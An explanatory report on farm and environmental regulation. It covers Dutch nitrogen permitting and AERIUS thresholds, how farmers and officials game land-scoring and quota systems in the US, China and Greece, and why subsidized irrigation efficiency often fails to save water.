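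The court's ruling did not depend on finding that AERIUS misjudged the wind or the chemistry. The doubtful part was the forecast that governments would carry out their plans, which the programme treated as certain. Even a perfect dispersion model could not have predicted whether they would.

The law protects particular sites, so a good national average was not enough. A forecast of national deposition can be roughly right even when hundreds of individual hexagons receive more than expected.

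### The farmers who had followed the rules

The ruling was hardest on some of the smallest polluters. Permits that were already final stayed valid, although Stibbe warned that authorities might still be able to revoke them. Farmers who had only filed a notification had no permit to rely on, so a farm that added 5 mol under a final permit was legally safer than a neighbour that had notified an addition of 0.5 mol.

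According to Stibbe, the minister told parliament in June 2019 that more than 3,300 activities had been registered under the exemption. DutchNews.nl's *Council of State warns Wiersma over plans for unlicensed farmers* (2025) put the number of affected businesses at about 2,500, most of them livestock farms. The figures need not conflict, since the first counts activities rather than businesses.

The government promised to legalize these businesses and gave them until 1 March 2025 to obtain permits. Only eight had obtained them by then. Many farmers said they could not cut emissions without money to modernize their barns or shrink their herds. Meanwhile, the environmental group Mobilisation for the Environment had sent the provinces more than 100 demands to enforce the law. Its spokesman, Johan Vollenbroek, said it would take the biggest companies to court rather than every farmer. The provinces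 were reluctant to punish people for the state's mistake, and the Council of State accepted that they could delay enforcement until July 2025.

Femke Wiersma, then agriculture minister, proposed three more years. The Council of State, which also advises on draft laws, doubted that extra time would achieve much without targeted measures to reduce nitrogen. Parliament's lower house nevertheless approved the extension and a wider range of ways to help the notifiers on 30 September 2025, according to the Ministerie van LVVN's *Brief van de minister van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur* (2025).

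Other sectors suffered too. Hordijk wrote in 2024 that authorities had issued hardly any nitrogen permits since 2019, and lawsuits targeted a motorway link, Schiphol airport and a carbon storage project. Opponents of the policy, many of them farmers, blocked motorways and besieged public buildings, and some threatened politicians.

### A cut-off of 0.07 grams

Without the PAS, authorities had to assess each project separately, and the smallest amount that AERIUS Calculator reports became decisive. That amount is 0.005 mol per hectare a year, and the software treats anything lower as zero. It equals 0.07 grams of nitrogen spread over an area larger than a football pitch, a hundred-thousandth of what the most sensitive pools described above can tolerate. Under the PAS, a farm could add up to 200 times that amount by sending in a notification.

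Accounts differ on where this number came from. Petersen (2025), in *Expertoordeel rekenkundige ondergrens bij project-specifieke berekeningen van stikstofdeposities*, an opinion for the agriculture ministry, wrote that RIVM's experts chose it for practical computing reasons, because calculating more decimals made the system unstable and very slow. He also quoted a 2024 study by the research organization TNO, which described it as a policy choice, a stand-in for zero that reflected the duty of precaution. On either account, nobody derived the number from what the model can reliably calculate.

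In 2012, before the programme began, the national commission on environmental impact assessment warned the government that AERIUS appeared more accurate, hectare by hectare, than its data and models allowed.

In 2020 the committee led by Hordijk found the Dutch system of measurements and models good enough for calculating nitrogen nationally, but judged AERIUS Calculator unfit for permitting. Policy required far more local detail from the calculator than the science could provide.

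These findings are compatible because many local errors cancel out over a whole country, and RIVM can calibrate its national totals against measurements. But no instrument can pick out one barn's nitrogen on a hectare several kilometres away. Petersen put the limit of detection at around 10 mol, some 2,000 times the cut-off. Larger results for a single hectare can also be wrong by more than a factor of two to three, so a calculated 3 mol might really be 1 or 9.

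An error of that size does not always change the decision. If the calculated figure for a barn is 0.3 mol and the true figure is only a third of that, the barn is still well above the 0.005 mol cut-off. The error matters more for farms near the cut-off and for those that want to offset new pollution with cuts at another farm, since officials must then compare two uncertain numbers.

The committee also found AERIUS unfair because it used one dispersion model for roads and another for barns, and counted a road's nitrogen only within 5 kilometres but a barn's at any distance. The government has since applied a 25-kilometre limit to every source. Hordijk reported in 2024 that AERIUS still used the two dispersion models and the one-hectare scale. The government had not adopted the committee's proposal to calculate deposition over clusters of hexagons with the same habitat, which would have reduced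 the uncertainty.

### Does undetectable mean zero?

Petersen proposes a cut-off of 1 mol per hectare per year. He starts from the gap between measured and modelled concentrations of ammonia in the air, typically about 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre. If ammonia settles at 1 centimetre per second, that gap amounts to 9.3 mol per hectare over a year, and a smaller contribution could not be distinguished from noise. He sets the cut-off at about a tenth of that amount so that better instruments will not make it obsolete for many years. In practice AERIUS would round to whole moles, so anything under 0.5 mol would count as zero.

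Petersen can point to Germany and Ireland, which use a cut-off of 21 mol and don't prescribe a single model. Meester adds that Denmark uses 35 mol and that France and Italy don't consider nitrogen deposition at all. Petersen also had 15 institutes and individuals review his opinion, and found support but not unanimity. He argues that his figure matches the old PAS limit of 1 mol only by coincidence, because policymakers chose that limit as an exemption, while his figure marks the limit of what the model can show.

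The figure still involves judgement. TNO also tried to derive a lower limit from the model's uncertainties and from the noise in total deposition, but neither attempt produced one. It also said that the higher cut-offs used abroad are not purely scientific. Petersen himself says the limit can be fixed only to the nearest order of magnitude, so the evidence is stronger for a limit much higher than 0.005 than for a limit of exactly 1.

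Meester wants to go much further and stop using both AERIUS and critical deposition values. He read 133 official nature analyses and found almost no acknowledgement that their numbers were uncertain. He also cites Goodhart's law, arguing that the country set out to protect nature but ended up managing nitrogen, which is a bad proxy if it leads people to neglect everything else a habitat needs.

Petersen (2025) replied in *Review van eindverslag onderzoek Ronald Meester*, defending the model for national totals. He accused Meester of confusing Monitor with Calculator, and rejected the claim that nobody measures deposition, since researchers do so at a few places. He argued that officials need models to link sources to effects because so much pollution is invisible, and that policy based on observation alone would be piecemeal and always late. But he agreed with much of the criticism of using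 the model for permits. A 2024 audit of RIVM that he chaired had found AERIUS suitable for national and regional trends but advised against using it for permitting.

The Hordijk committee itself made a serious argument for the strict cut-off. It acknowledged that the uncertainty was far larger than 0.005 mol but considered the practice necessary for the time being, to stop many small additions from becoming a large one. If 100 barns each add 0.4 mol to the same hectare of fen, together they add 40 mol, or 8 percent of the 500 mol it can tolerate, yet with a cut-off of 0.5 mol none of them would count. The committee thought permit limits could rise once firm national targets were cutting emissions at source.

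Petersen answers that a permit decision concerns one project, and nobody can attribute an effect to a project whose contribution is indistinguishable from zero. The small additions would still show up in AERIUS Monitor, and the state would still have to deal with them. This reasoning about evidence is sound, but it protects a fen only if the state acts on the total, and Backes and Petersen themselves write that the national government has failed year after year to take enough measures.

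Backes and Petersen set out two ways a court might treat a higher cut-off. It could accept that the best science cannot link so small a deposition to its source, and leave the accumulated effect to the state's general duty to protect nature. The Council of State accepted the 25-kilometre limit in 2023 on largely this reasoning. Alternatively, the court could conclude that nobody can rule out extra deposition. On that view, the higher cut-off is worse science than the present one because it systematically underestimates deposition on protected sites. The Council's advisory division made this point about underestimation in March 2025. Backes and Petersen consider the outcome impossible to predict.

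A study for the provinces predicts that the higher cut-off will have a negligible effect on average deposition but a meaningful one in some places. Backes and Petersen therefore advise the government to combine the higher cut-off with binding measures that prevent local increases. Voluntary buyouts would be too uncertain, and the state could not also use the same reductions to legalize the stranded notifiers.

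### Offsetting becomes harder

For years, many businesses avoided the problem by offsetting a new source against an old one. A dairy farmer might replace a leaky barn with a larger, cleaner one and show that total deposition would not rise. If the old barn was on the same farm, this counted as internal offsetting and needed no nature permit.

The Council of State changed that on 18 December 2024 in two rulings, on the rendering company Rendac and the Amer power station. As De Brauw's *Nitrogen crisis* (2025) explains, officials must now first assess the whole project as it would be after the change, including the parts that already had permission. If it might harm a protected site, the owner needs a permit. Only at that stage may officials count the old barn's emissions in the project's favour, and only if the state does not need to cut those emissions anyway to protect nature. Emissions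 that an old environmental permit allowed but that never occurred generally do not count.

The second condition applies the logic of the 2019 judgment to individual farms. De Brauw, a law firm, objects that it burdens applicants with obligations that belong to the state. The firm also warns that owners will lose their reason to invest in cleaner technology if authorities let them keep less of the old allowance. Both concerns are fair, but without the condition, a pollution cut that the state needs to help a deteriorating site recover would be used to allow new animals.

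The following month, in a case brought by Greenpeace, a court in The Hague ruled that the state was acting unlawfully by failing to stop the decline of nitrogen-sensitive habitats. The ruling did not directly affect individual permits, but it increased the pressure for a national plan.

### Controlling what leaves the farm

On 3 November 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to replace the legal targets based on critical deposition values. The existing law requires deposition to be below those values across 74 percent of sensitive protected nature by 2035. The new targets would limit emissions from agriculture, industry and transport, and the farm target would be set in kilotonnes. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026) presents emissions as something sectors can control, whereas the critical values change over time. Nieuwe Oogst's *Nieuwe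 wet verlegt koers in stikstofaanpak* (2026) calls the approach fundamentally different from the previous law.

In 2024, Hordijk had argued for a shift in focus towards emissions. He proposed adding costs to AERIUS and using it to calculate the cheapest way to reduce deposition across larger areas. This would make AERIUS an optimizer that minimizes cost, with nature protection as a constraint. He also proposed putting a price on nitrogen, for example through tradable emission rights.

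An emission target removes the need to predict where each farm's ammonia will land, but it still relies on modelling because emission figures are mostly calculated. Hordijk noted that new types of barn still need reliable emission factors. A national total is also a rough proxy for the health of nature, since a kilogram of ammonia released beside a bog harms the bog more than one released far away. To address this, the cabinet plans to limit livestock density, fertilizer and pesticides in zones around vulnerable sites. Provinces have until September 2028 to propose their own plans, and the minister can switch off a national rule in an area that doesn't need it.

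The package that the cabinet agreed in June required farmers to cut ammonia by 42 to 46 percent (Gore-Langton, *Cabinet stands firm on nitrogen plans after heated debate*, 2026). In *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik* (2026), the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) judged the farm target achievable, but said that with the measures worked out so far, farmers' livestock rights would still need to fall by 5 to 10 percent. According to Dagblad010's *Van Essen* (2026), the agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, replied that new rules on spreading manure would close the gap, and the agency agreed that they could. The agency's estimate assumed that everyone would comply and that every measure would go to plan.

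Even then, PBL expects more than half of the sensitive area to exceed its critical deposition value in 2035, although by much less than now. European law will protect those sites whatever targets Dutch law contains. The agency concluded that permits will become easier to get only if authorities can show for each site that other measures, such as raising the water table, are enough to prevent decline.

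### A higher threshold from July 2027

The cabinet also wants to raise the calculation threshold on 1 July 2027, half a year earlier than planned. It expects this to help housing projects and many of the stranded notifiers. Rijksoverheid lists what must happen first:

- The emission targets and the package of measures must be final.
- The rules for the zones around vulnerable nature must have legal form.
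- So must "control measures" to prevent unwanted regional increases in deposition.

Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* (2026) reports that the numbers of goats, calves and beef cattle are not allowed to rise, and that Van Essen wants a rule to stop a long series of small projects from adding up to a large amount of nitrogen. These conditions address the accumulation argument. They are also stricter than the PAS, because the measures must be legally in place before anyone benefits.

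But a rule can be in force long before it reduces any pollution. The first measurement of progress towards the new targets is due in early 2028, about half a year after the threshold is supposed to rise. Van Essen expects the conditions to deal with the legal risks, but legal experts told the press they fear a court will strike down the threshold, as the Council of State did with the exemption for notifiers. If that happens, the authorities may not know which farms are affected because, as Backes and Petersen point out, nobody would have to report projects below the new threshold.

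## What goes wrong when a score, a quota or a map assigns land?

Governments use written rules to decide whether a farm may expand, as the Dutch permit rules do, and also whether a field stays in crops, returns to grass, or counts as someone's pasture. The United States scores farmers' offers to retire cropland and accepts those that score highest. China sets a minimum area of farmland and requires builders to replace any they take. Greece assigned public pasture to livestock farmers on paper so that they could claim EU subsidies. In all three countries, extra points or hectares are worth money, so there is a constant risk that people will game the rules.

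### How the United States scores land for retirement

The Conservation Reserve Program (CRP) pays American landowners a yearly rent to stop growing crops on erodible or otherwise sensitive land and keep it under grass, trees or wildlife habitat for 10 to 15 years. Congress created it in 1985 and now caps it at 27 million acres. In its main competition, the general signup, each landowner offers a parcel, proposes what to plant there and names a rent. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ranks the offers by an Environmental Benefits Index. The points below come from the Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program (CRP)* (2025), a fact sheet for applicants.

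| Component | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 0 to 100 | Plant cover, pollinator habitat, location in a wildlife priority zone |
| Water quality | 0 to 100 | Location in a water quality zone, risk to drinking water from leaching, soil washing into streams |
| Erosion on the farm | 10 to 100 | How easily wind or water erodes the soil |
| Lasting benefits | 0 to 50 | Cover likely to stay after the contract ends, above all new hardwood trees |
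| Air quality | 3 to 45 | Less windblown dust, location in an air quality zone, carbon storage |
| Cost | Set after offers close, plus up to 25 | A low rent, and a bid below the parcel's maximum |

Some points depend on the land and others on what the farmer proposes. A stand of one introduced grass earns no points for cover, while a native mix of at least five species earns 50. Points for erosion rise steeply in the middle of the scale, from 29 at an erodibility rating of 11 to 92 at a rating of 17. A farmer who splits a field and offers only its most erodible acres can therefore gain many points, and the agency advises farmers to do this. It also tells them that no decision they make matters more than the choice of cover. This response to the index is healthy because farmers raise their scores by giving the agency what it wants.

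### Two offers and one weight

The index has to trade environmental benefits against money. Jacobs, Thurman and Marra (2014), in *The Effect of Conservation Priority Areas on Bidding Behavior*, give the formula USDA used to calculate cost points in three signups between 1997 and 2000. Apart from some small bonuses, the formula was a × (1 − r/b), where r is the rent per acre the landowner asks for, b is a national ceiling on rent, and a is the weight on cost. USDA set a at 125 and b at $165.

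Suppose a farmer in Iowa offers good land beside a polluted river for $120 an acre, and a farmer in eastern Colorado offers dry, windblown land for $40. USDA can accept only one offer.

| | Iowa offer | Colorado offer |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental points | 230 | 190 |
| Rent per acre | $120 | $40 |
| Cost points if a = 125 | 34 | 95 |
| **Total if a = 125** | **264** | **285** |
| Cost points if a = 50 | 14 | 38 |
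| **Total if a = 50** | **244** | **228** |

Lowering the weight from 125 to 50 moves Iowa ahead of Colorado, with the order flipping at 82.5, even though the land, plants and rents stay the same. Measuring soil or water can't determine the right weight, because the weight sets how much rent per acre the government will pay for an environmental point, which is $1.32 at a weight of 125 and $3.30 at 50.

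The choice also affects which problems the money goes towards. Research reviewed by Jacobs and colleagues found that land prone to wind erosion tends to be cheap, and land whose retirement would help rivers expensive. A heavy weight on cost therefore favours dust control on the plains over cleaner water in the Corn Belt. According to DTN's *USDA Wraps Up Competitive CRP Signup* (2026), Colorado had 3.11 million acres in the programme in January 2026, more than any other state, at an average rent of $23.31. Much of the programme's land now enters outside the general signup, so the index can account for only part of that total.

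### How farmers learned the winning price

In the first signups, in the late 1980s, USDA set a maximum rent for each area and accepted every eligible bid at or below it, without using an index. Officials did not announce the maximums, but farmers soon worked them out. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the share of bids exactly matching the maximum rose from 3 percent in the first signup to 63 percent by the fifth.

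Congress had told USDA how many acres to enrol, and officials worried about falling short, so in many areas they set the maximum rent they would pay at two or three times the local rate. GAO estimated that USDA could have enrolled 17 million acres in the mountain and plains states for about $25 an acre instead of $42, saving $296 million a year. For this estimate, GAO assumed that farmers there would have responded to lower rents as farmers did elsewhere. But the bids leave little doubt that farmers were asking for what USDA would pay, because land values vary too much for most owners to have arrived at the same price independently.

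A bonus meant to encourage tree planting was even less effective. USDA added $5 an acre to the maximum rent in five southeastern states, but it paid the increase whether or not the farmer planted trees. Tree planting fell from about 13 percent of the land enrolled in the first signup to about 6 percent in the second. A corn bonus, which USDA paid only to farmers who retired corn land, worked much better.

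GAO suggested that USDA cap the acreage or rank bids by their benefits, so that nobody could know the winning price beforehand. USDA tried an index with secret rules in the early 1990s and then introduced the present one, which lets landowners see their environmental points, but not the cutoff score, before they bid. The Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program General Signup 66* (2026) says that the Secretary of Agriculture sets the cutoff after the signup ends, and warns that a score that was high enough in the past may not be now.

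Farmers still adjust their bids to their scores, though less dramatically. Jacobs and colleagues studied bidding in the three signups between 1997 and 2000, which drew about 270,000 offers. Landowners asked for about 4 cents more per acre for each extra environmental point in one Iowa district, and about 1 cent more in one North Dakota district. Extra points for land in a priority area sometimes led owners to ask for more and sometimes for less, because a landowner can use them either to earn more or to improve the chance of winning.

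*Options for Improving Conservation Programs* (Hellerstein, Higgins and Roberts, 2015) found that owners whose land automatically earned many points tended to bid closer to their parcel's maximum rent and to propose less valuable cover. They expected to win anyway, so they had little reason to pay for a better seed mix. The maximum rent also keeps out any owner who could earn more by farming, even if their land would greatly benefit wildlife.

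Hellerstein and colleagues tested an alternative that ranks each bid against an estimate of what the land is worth, with no fixed maximum. It cut costs by up to 18 percent in classroom experiments, which are weak evidence of how farmers would behave with their own land at stake.

Scoring offers of land works only if there is real competition among them. According to the Farm Service Agency's *USDA Accepts 2.2 Million Acres Through 2026 Conservation Reserve Program Enrollment* (2026), landowners offered nearly 2.5 million acres across all the 2026 signups, and USDA accepted 2.2 million. The agency called the process highly competitive, but a landowner with an above-average score was unlikely to be rejected.

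### Paying for grass that would have grown anyway

Studies of the CRP report less erosion, cleaner water, more wildlife habitat and more carbon in the soil. Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, point out that these studies typically ignore what the owners would have done without a contract. Both the studies and the index rest on the assumption that the owners would have grown crops.

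To test this, the two economists compared offers that scored just above the cutoff, which won contracts, with offers just below it, which did not. The land in the two groups was otherwise much alike. They studied seven auctions from 2009 to 2021, using satellite images to see who grew crops afterwards. If every winner near the cutoff had given up crops because of the contract, the difference in cropland between the groups would have equalled the area under contract. It was only about a quarter of that, so roughly three in four of these winners would have kept the land out of crops without being paid.

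These landowners had not cheated. The index rewards low rents, and someone with a field hardly worth ploughing can accept a low rent. Aspelund and Russo found that the lowest bidders were the least likely to have grown crops. The index scores what the land will provide under contract without accounting for what it would provide anyway.

Other evidence supports the result but makes it less bleak. USDA rejected 82 percent of offers in 2016, when it set the cutoff at 292 points (the previous high was 269). The USDA Economic Research Service's *What happened to land rejected from the Conservation Reserve Program* followed 33,629 of the rejected fields for three years. Nearly half the acreage, excluding land that entered the programme by another route, went into row crops such as corn, soybeans and wheat. Looking only at land near the 2016 cutoff, researchers estimated that an extra acre in the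 programme replaces 0.30 acres of cropland, close to Aspelund and Russo's figure, along with 0.32 acres of grass and 0.25 acres of mixed forage. Outside the programme, an owner may graze or cut that grass and forage, while a contract may require a richer mix of plants, so some of the winners who would not have grown crops probably still provide a benefit that satellite images of cropland cannot measure.

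New applicants were more likely than returning ones to plant crops after a rejection. USDA could therefore take more land out of crops by favouring newcomers, but wildlife habitat takes years to develop, and returning land may already have it. Aspelund and Russo propose adding a contract's likely effect to the score, using predictors such as soil productivity. In their model, each auction now produces net benefits of $126 million, and a revised score would add $284 million. Those amounts depend on borrowed dollar values for environmental benefits, but some gain is plausible.

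### China's minimum area of farmland

China feeds nearly a fifth of the world's people on less than 9 percent of its farmland. Its government has set a minimum farmland area of 1.8 billion mu, or 120 million hectares, which officials call the red line. Paddy fields beside a growing city are worth far more as building plots than as rice land, and local governments have long relied on income from land sales. Once a developer builds on a field, it is unlikely to be farmed again. A country that cannot be sure of buying grain in a crisis has good reason to stop each city from deciding alone how much farmland to build on. A minimum area is also easier to enforce than a promise of future harvests.

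A replacement rule supports the minimum. When a local government approves building on farmland, it must ensure that an equal area of new farmland is created elsewhere. *Spatial–temporal distribution of farmland occupation and compensation* (Li, Shangguan and colleagues, 2025) dates the rule to 1997.

Analysts help to enforce it by comparing satellite images from different dates and marking the patches that have changed. A uniform grey patch may be stripped ground, and a patch with straight edges and a new colour may be a field converted to another use. Local officials then inspect the marked sites and report to higher levels. Since 2008 the state has been able to discipline local leaders if illegal building accounts for 15 percent or more of the farmland lost to construction in a year.

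The method works best against new buildings, which are easy to see from above, and is weaker at judging replacement land. An image may show a newly levelled terrace but not whether the soil is deep enough for a crop or whether water reaches it. The county that needs the replacement land also arranges it, so its officials have a motive to overstate what they have made, as Soviet officials overstated cotton harvests. National inspectors have found replacement fields that were smaller than reported or that nobody farmed.

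### Equal areas, unequal land

A county could obey the rule and still lose most of the grain. Suppose a city builds on 100 hectares of paddy that yield 12 tonnes a hectare each year, and the county replaces them with 100 hectares of terraced hillside that yield 4 tonnes a hectare. The farmland total stays the same, but the annual harvest falls from 1,200 tonnes to 400.

Researchers who mapped China's cropland from 1990 to 2015 found a similar pattern nationally. Cities had taken southern land yielding about 8.5 tonnes a hectare, while farmers had opened new land yielding about 4.5 tonnes in the north-east and 2.9 in the north-west. The researchers linked this shift to about a third more irrigation water, a fifth more fertilizer and a 3 percent loss of natural habitat. The replacement rule cannot explain all of the shift, because for most of the rule's history counties and provinces had to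 find replacement land within their own borders. Farmers also had their own reasons to plough the northern plains.

In a hilly province, the flat land is usually already in use, so replacement fields tend to be uphill. This works against another Chinese policy, which has paid farmers since 1999 to turn steep cropland back into forest. Replacement fields may also be far from the village. Households with few workers often abandon distant plots, and an abandoned terrace produces no food even if it still counts towards the target.

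Another comparison covered counties that had to restore different amounts of cropland. Where the requirements were heavier, sown area stayed roughly stable but total grain output fell noticeably, even though the policy is meant to secure grain. In the north-east, sown area grew substantially and productivity dropped. Counties with heavy requirements may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

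Central government instructions from 2017 address this problem by requiring replacement land to match the lost land in quality as well as area, with paddy replacing paddy. Counties can also get credit for improving existing fields. In the example above, it would take 300 hectares of hillside to replace the lost 1,200 tonnes. If that hillside is woodland, a rule that counts grain but still ignores habitat would triple the clearing. Irrigating or levelling existing fields avoids this, though it may use scarce water.

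### Orchards and parks back into grain

The replacement rule originally covered only land lost to construction. According to national land surveys, China lost 113 million mu of farmland (about 7.5 million hectares) between 2009 and 2019. Officials attributed most of the loss to orchards, tree planting and other changes in rural land use, which the original rule did not cover. The total had moved closer to the red line but was still above it, at about 128 million hectares.

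The government responded by tightening control over what farmers grow. In 2020 it told local authorities to stop the conversion of farmland to other uses and to keep good farmland in grain. Some local authorities ordered farmers to clear fruit trees and timber. Chengdu planted rice, wheat and rapeseed on parts of a belt of parkland that it had built around the city only a few years earlier.

Some of this land had been good grain land, and restoring it may be cheaper than terracing a hillside. But an orchard takes years to bear fruit, so a farmer who has to clear one loses the investment as well as the next crop. In many places, official policy had encouraged farmers to plant the trees as rural development, yet the same orchards could count as violations in the next decade.

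The central government later told local authorities to treat cases differently and to allow transition periods that suit the crop. In 2024 it also extended the replacement rule to every kind of farmland loss, so farmland turned into an orchard must now be replaced, just like farmland used for a factory. This means the count no longer misses such losses, but it also increases demand for replacement land, which puts more pressure on slopes and habitats unless the quality rules work.

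### Pasture on paper in Greece

The EU pays farm subsidies largely by the hectare. To collect them, a livestock farmer needs payment entitlements and enough eligible land to use them on. This caused difficulty in Greece, where much of the grazing land is public, rough and unfenced, and herders have shared it for generations without leases. Greece was supposed to draw up plans showing which herds used which pastures, but the plans were years late.

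In the meantime, the state used what it called a technical solution. OPEKEPE, the agency that pays out EU farm money in Greece, divided public pasture among livestock farmers on paper according to the animals they had registered. A herder on Crete could be assigned 50 hectares on a mountain in northern Greece and claim a subsidy for them without ever grazing sheep there.

For an honest herder this was a reasonable stopgap. The sheep existed and grazed somewhere, and without the assignment the herder would have lost the payment because the state had not finished its paperwork. But it removed the important check that inspectors have on an ordinary farm, where they can visit the field in a claim and see whether the claimant uses it. If the rules do not require the claimant to use the land, an empty pasture does not show that the claim is false. The number of registered animals then matters more,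 and a false number can bring in more land and more money.

People also claimed pasture with false documents. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which investigates crimes against the EU budget, reports in *Greece* (2025) that between 2019 and 2022 many people presented themselves as young or new farmers and obtained entitlements from a national reserve by falsely claiming to own or lease pasture. Most of the land was public. Forged leases and official assignments on paper are both easier to pass off when nobody keeps a reliable record of who grazes where.

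A field visit would have exposed much of the fraud, which did not require sophisticated technology. Proto Thema's *European prosecutor targets illegal subsidies* (2025) reports that a prosecutor, Ms Thanou, accused OPEKEPE of carrying out no real audits despite signs of forgery. She argued that its staff should have visited the land to check whether the declared farming existed, whatever the agency's circulars said.

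### Who corrected the Greek system

The main corrections came from outside the agency. By March 2025, EPPO had charged 100 suspects, mostly livestock farmers from Crete, over €2.9 million in pasture subsidies paid between 2017 and 2020. In May 2025 it searched OPEKEPE because it suspected public officials of taking part in an organized fraud. To Vima's *OPEKEPE* reports that collecting digital evidence at the agency's headquarters took until four in the morning and that the prosecutors complained of a "lack of sincere cooperation".

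European Commission auditors had criticized Greek pasture claims for years, and in June 2025 the EU imposed a €392 million penalty for mismanagement of the subsidies between 2016 and 2023, according to The Cattle Site's *EU prosecutor seeks probe into Greek farm aid scandal*. OPEKEPE handled more than €2 billion a year, so the penalty was at most about 2.5 percent of what it paid out in those eight years. The Greek state bears the cost and must try to recover money from individual claimants. A minister and four senior officials resigned, and the government decided to close OPEKEPE and move its work to the tax authority.

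EPPO's *Greece* (2026) records that in April 2026 the European Chief Prosecutor asked the Greek parliament to lift the immunity of 11 sitting members. In May, an expert working with the prosecutors delivered a report that sharply reduced the estimated damage in those members' cases, and To Vima reported that the government planned to use it against the Chief Prosecutor. In July, EPPO indicted 22 people, including four of the members and several former senior officials, and dismissed the allegations against the other seven members. The indictments do not establish guilt, and the lower estimate covers only the members' cases, not the wider losses behind the EU penalty.

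### Which system coped best with gaming?

The American auction has done best, although farmers gamed it easily at first, when USDA accepted every bid below a maximum that they could work out. Gaming it has been harder since USDA made offers compete and began setting the cutoff after bidding closes. If landowners could predict the cutoff, offers would bunch just above it, but Aspelund and Russo found no bunching. They also found no evidence of owners breaking the rules in aerial photographs of more than 1,000 fields under contract.

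It also helps that landowners cannot change many of the facts that earn points, such as soil type and location, which come from maps. To qualify in 2026, new land generally had to have grown crops in at least four of the six years from 2012 to 2017, so a farmer could not plough up grassland and then ask for rent to restore it. Anyone who leaves a contract early must repay all the rent received, plus a 25 percent penalty.

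Greece had the weakest protection. Claimants supplied the facts that determined their payments, the technical solution meant those payments weren't tied to any particular grazed field, and the agency that should have checked the claims is under investigation. China's protection falls in between. Its satellites make it hard to hide a new factory on farmland, but checks on the quality of a replacement field rely much more on reports from officials who need the field to pass.

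The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, whose task is harder. USDA can reject an offer and wait for a better one next year, while a Chinese county has to find replacement land even when only bad land is left. A programme can also resist gaming and still be ineffective. Among American landowners near the cutoff, most of those paid for land they would not have cropped had followed every rule, so stricter enforcement would not prevent such payments.

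## What happens when rivers and irrigation are run to save water?

Even when everyone follows the rules, paying farmers to irrigate more efficiently can disappoint in the same way as paying for grass that would have grown anyway. Governments subsidize sprinklers, lined channels and automatic gates to save water. River agencies also empty shallow lakes early to limit evaporation, and cut deliveries when a forecast crosses a set threshold. Whether these measures leave more water in a river depends on what the managers count as a saving.

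### A saving that costs the river water

Suppose a river brings 200 units of water a year to an irrigation district. The district diverts 100 units, and its crops consume 60. The other 40 drain off the fields or seep through the soil back to the river as return flow. The district then replaces its flooded furrows with drip lines. It now diverts only 80 units, but the crops consume 76 and only 4 return to the river.

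| | Diverted | Consumed | Returned | Left in the river downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 100 | 60 | 40 | 140 |
| After the upgrade | 80 | 76 | 4 | 124 |
| After the upgrade, with consumption capped at 60 | 63 | 60 | 3 | 140 |

The district can truthfully report that it diverts 20 units less, even though the river downstream has lost 16. The cap in the last row only restores the downstream flow to its earlier level. Raising the flow above that level would require crops to consume less water than they did before farmers installed drip irrigation. The cap does help the stretch between the intake and the drains, which would carry 137 units instead of 100.

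The example assumes that all the unconsumed water returns to the river. Some of it might sink into salty groundwater or evaporate from a ditch, and preventing that loss is a real saving. In this district, the upgrade helps the river only if less than about 56 percent of the unconsumed water was reaching it before. An agency needs to know where its drainage goes before it can tell whether an upgrade saves water.

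Ignoring return flows transfers water from one group of users to another, according to Atlas of Science's *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*. The farmer with subsidized drip lines gains water, and a wetland or a town may lose it.

### Why farmers use more

Crops might consume 76 units of water, up from 60, because efficient equipment makes each unit more productive. A farmer then has a reason to irrigate more land or switch to a better-paying crop that needs more water. The extra use that follows an efficiency gain is called the rebound effect.

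Farmers in western Kansas irrigate from wells, often with long sprinkler arms that turn around a central point. Many lowered the nozzles closer to the crop so that less water would evaporate or drift away, and state and federal programmes shared the cost. In *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014) used records from more than 20,000 fields between 1996 and 2005 and found that pumping rose, partly because farmers switched to crops that need more water.

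Farmers chose when to convert, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the subsidy, and Lin, the second of the two economists, called such programmes "a well-intentioned policy gone awry" in *Paradox on the plains* (2013). Kansas limited how much each well could pump, but many farmers were below their limit and could legally pump more.

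Economists found a similar effect in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin. Irrigators who received subsidies for equipment on their farms increased their water extraction by 21 to 28 percent relative to those who received none.

Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider evidence in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* and concluded that greater efficiency rarely makes more water available to the public. They recommended that governments measure water across the whole basin, cap extractions and study how irrigators respond to subsidies. In a commentary for Policy Forum, members of the same team blamed lobbying by the farmers who benefit, and regulators who come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. Both may play a part. Another, simpler reason may be that a fall in diversions is easy to measure and looks like success.

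Upgrades can save water if they come with a limit on use. In Spain's Guadalquivir basin, the authorities reduced the water rights of modernized districts and restricted new irrigation, and economists found that water use fell. Pumping also fell in a Kansas district where farmers had agreed to a binding limit. But the cap has to limit how much water the crops consume. A cap of 80 units on diversions would have changed nothing in the district described earlier, because its crops could still consume 76.

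### How an automated canal saves water

Northern Victoria, in the south of the Murray–Darling Basin, has one of the world's largest automated irrigation networks. Before automation, workers set the channel gates by hand and guessed how much water farmers would draw over the next day or so. Sending too little would leave someone's crop dry, so they sent extra, and the surplus spilled out at the end of the channel.

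The new gates, which run on the distributed system Total Channel Control, divide each channel into a series of pools. A sensor at each gate measures the water level on both sides, and the software calculates the flow from those levels and the position of the gate. When a farmer at the far end starts irrigating:

1. The level in the last pool begins to fall.
2. The gate at the top of that pool opens to refill it, which lowers the pool above.
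3. Each gate upstream does the same, until more water enters from the main canal.
4. Because the farmer ordered the water in advance, the software can also open the upper gates early instead of waiting for the levels to drop.

If it rains and the farmer stops irrigating, the gates close in turn and the water stays in the channel. Operators can also find where the channel leaks by shutting the gates on a full pool overnight and seeing how far the water level drops.

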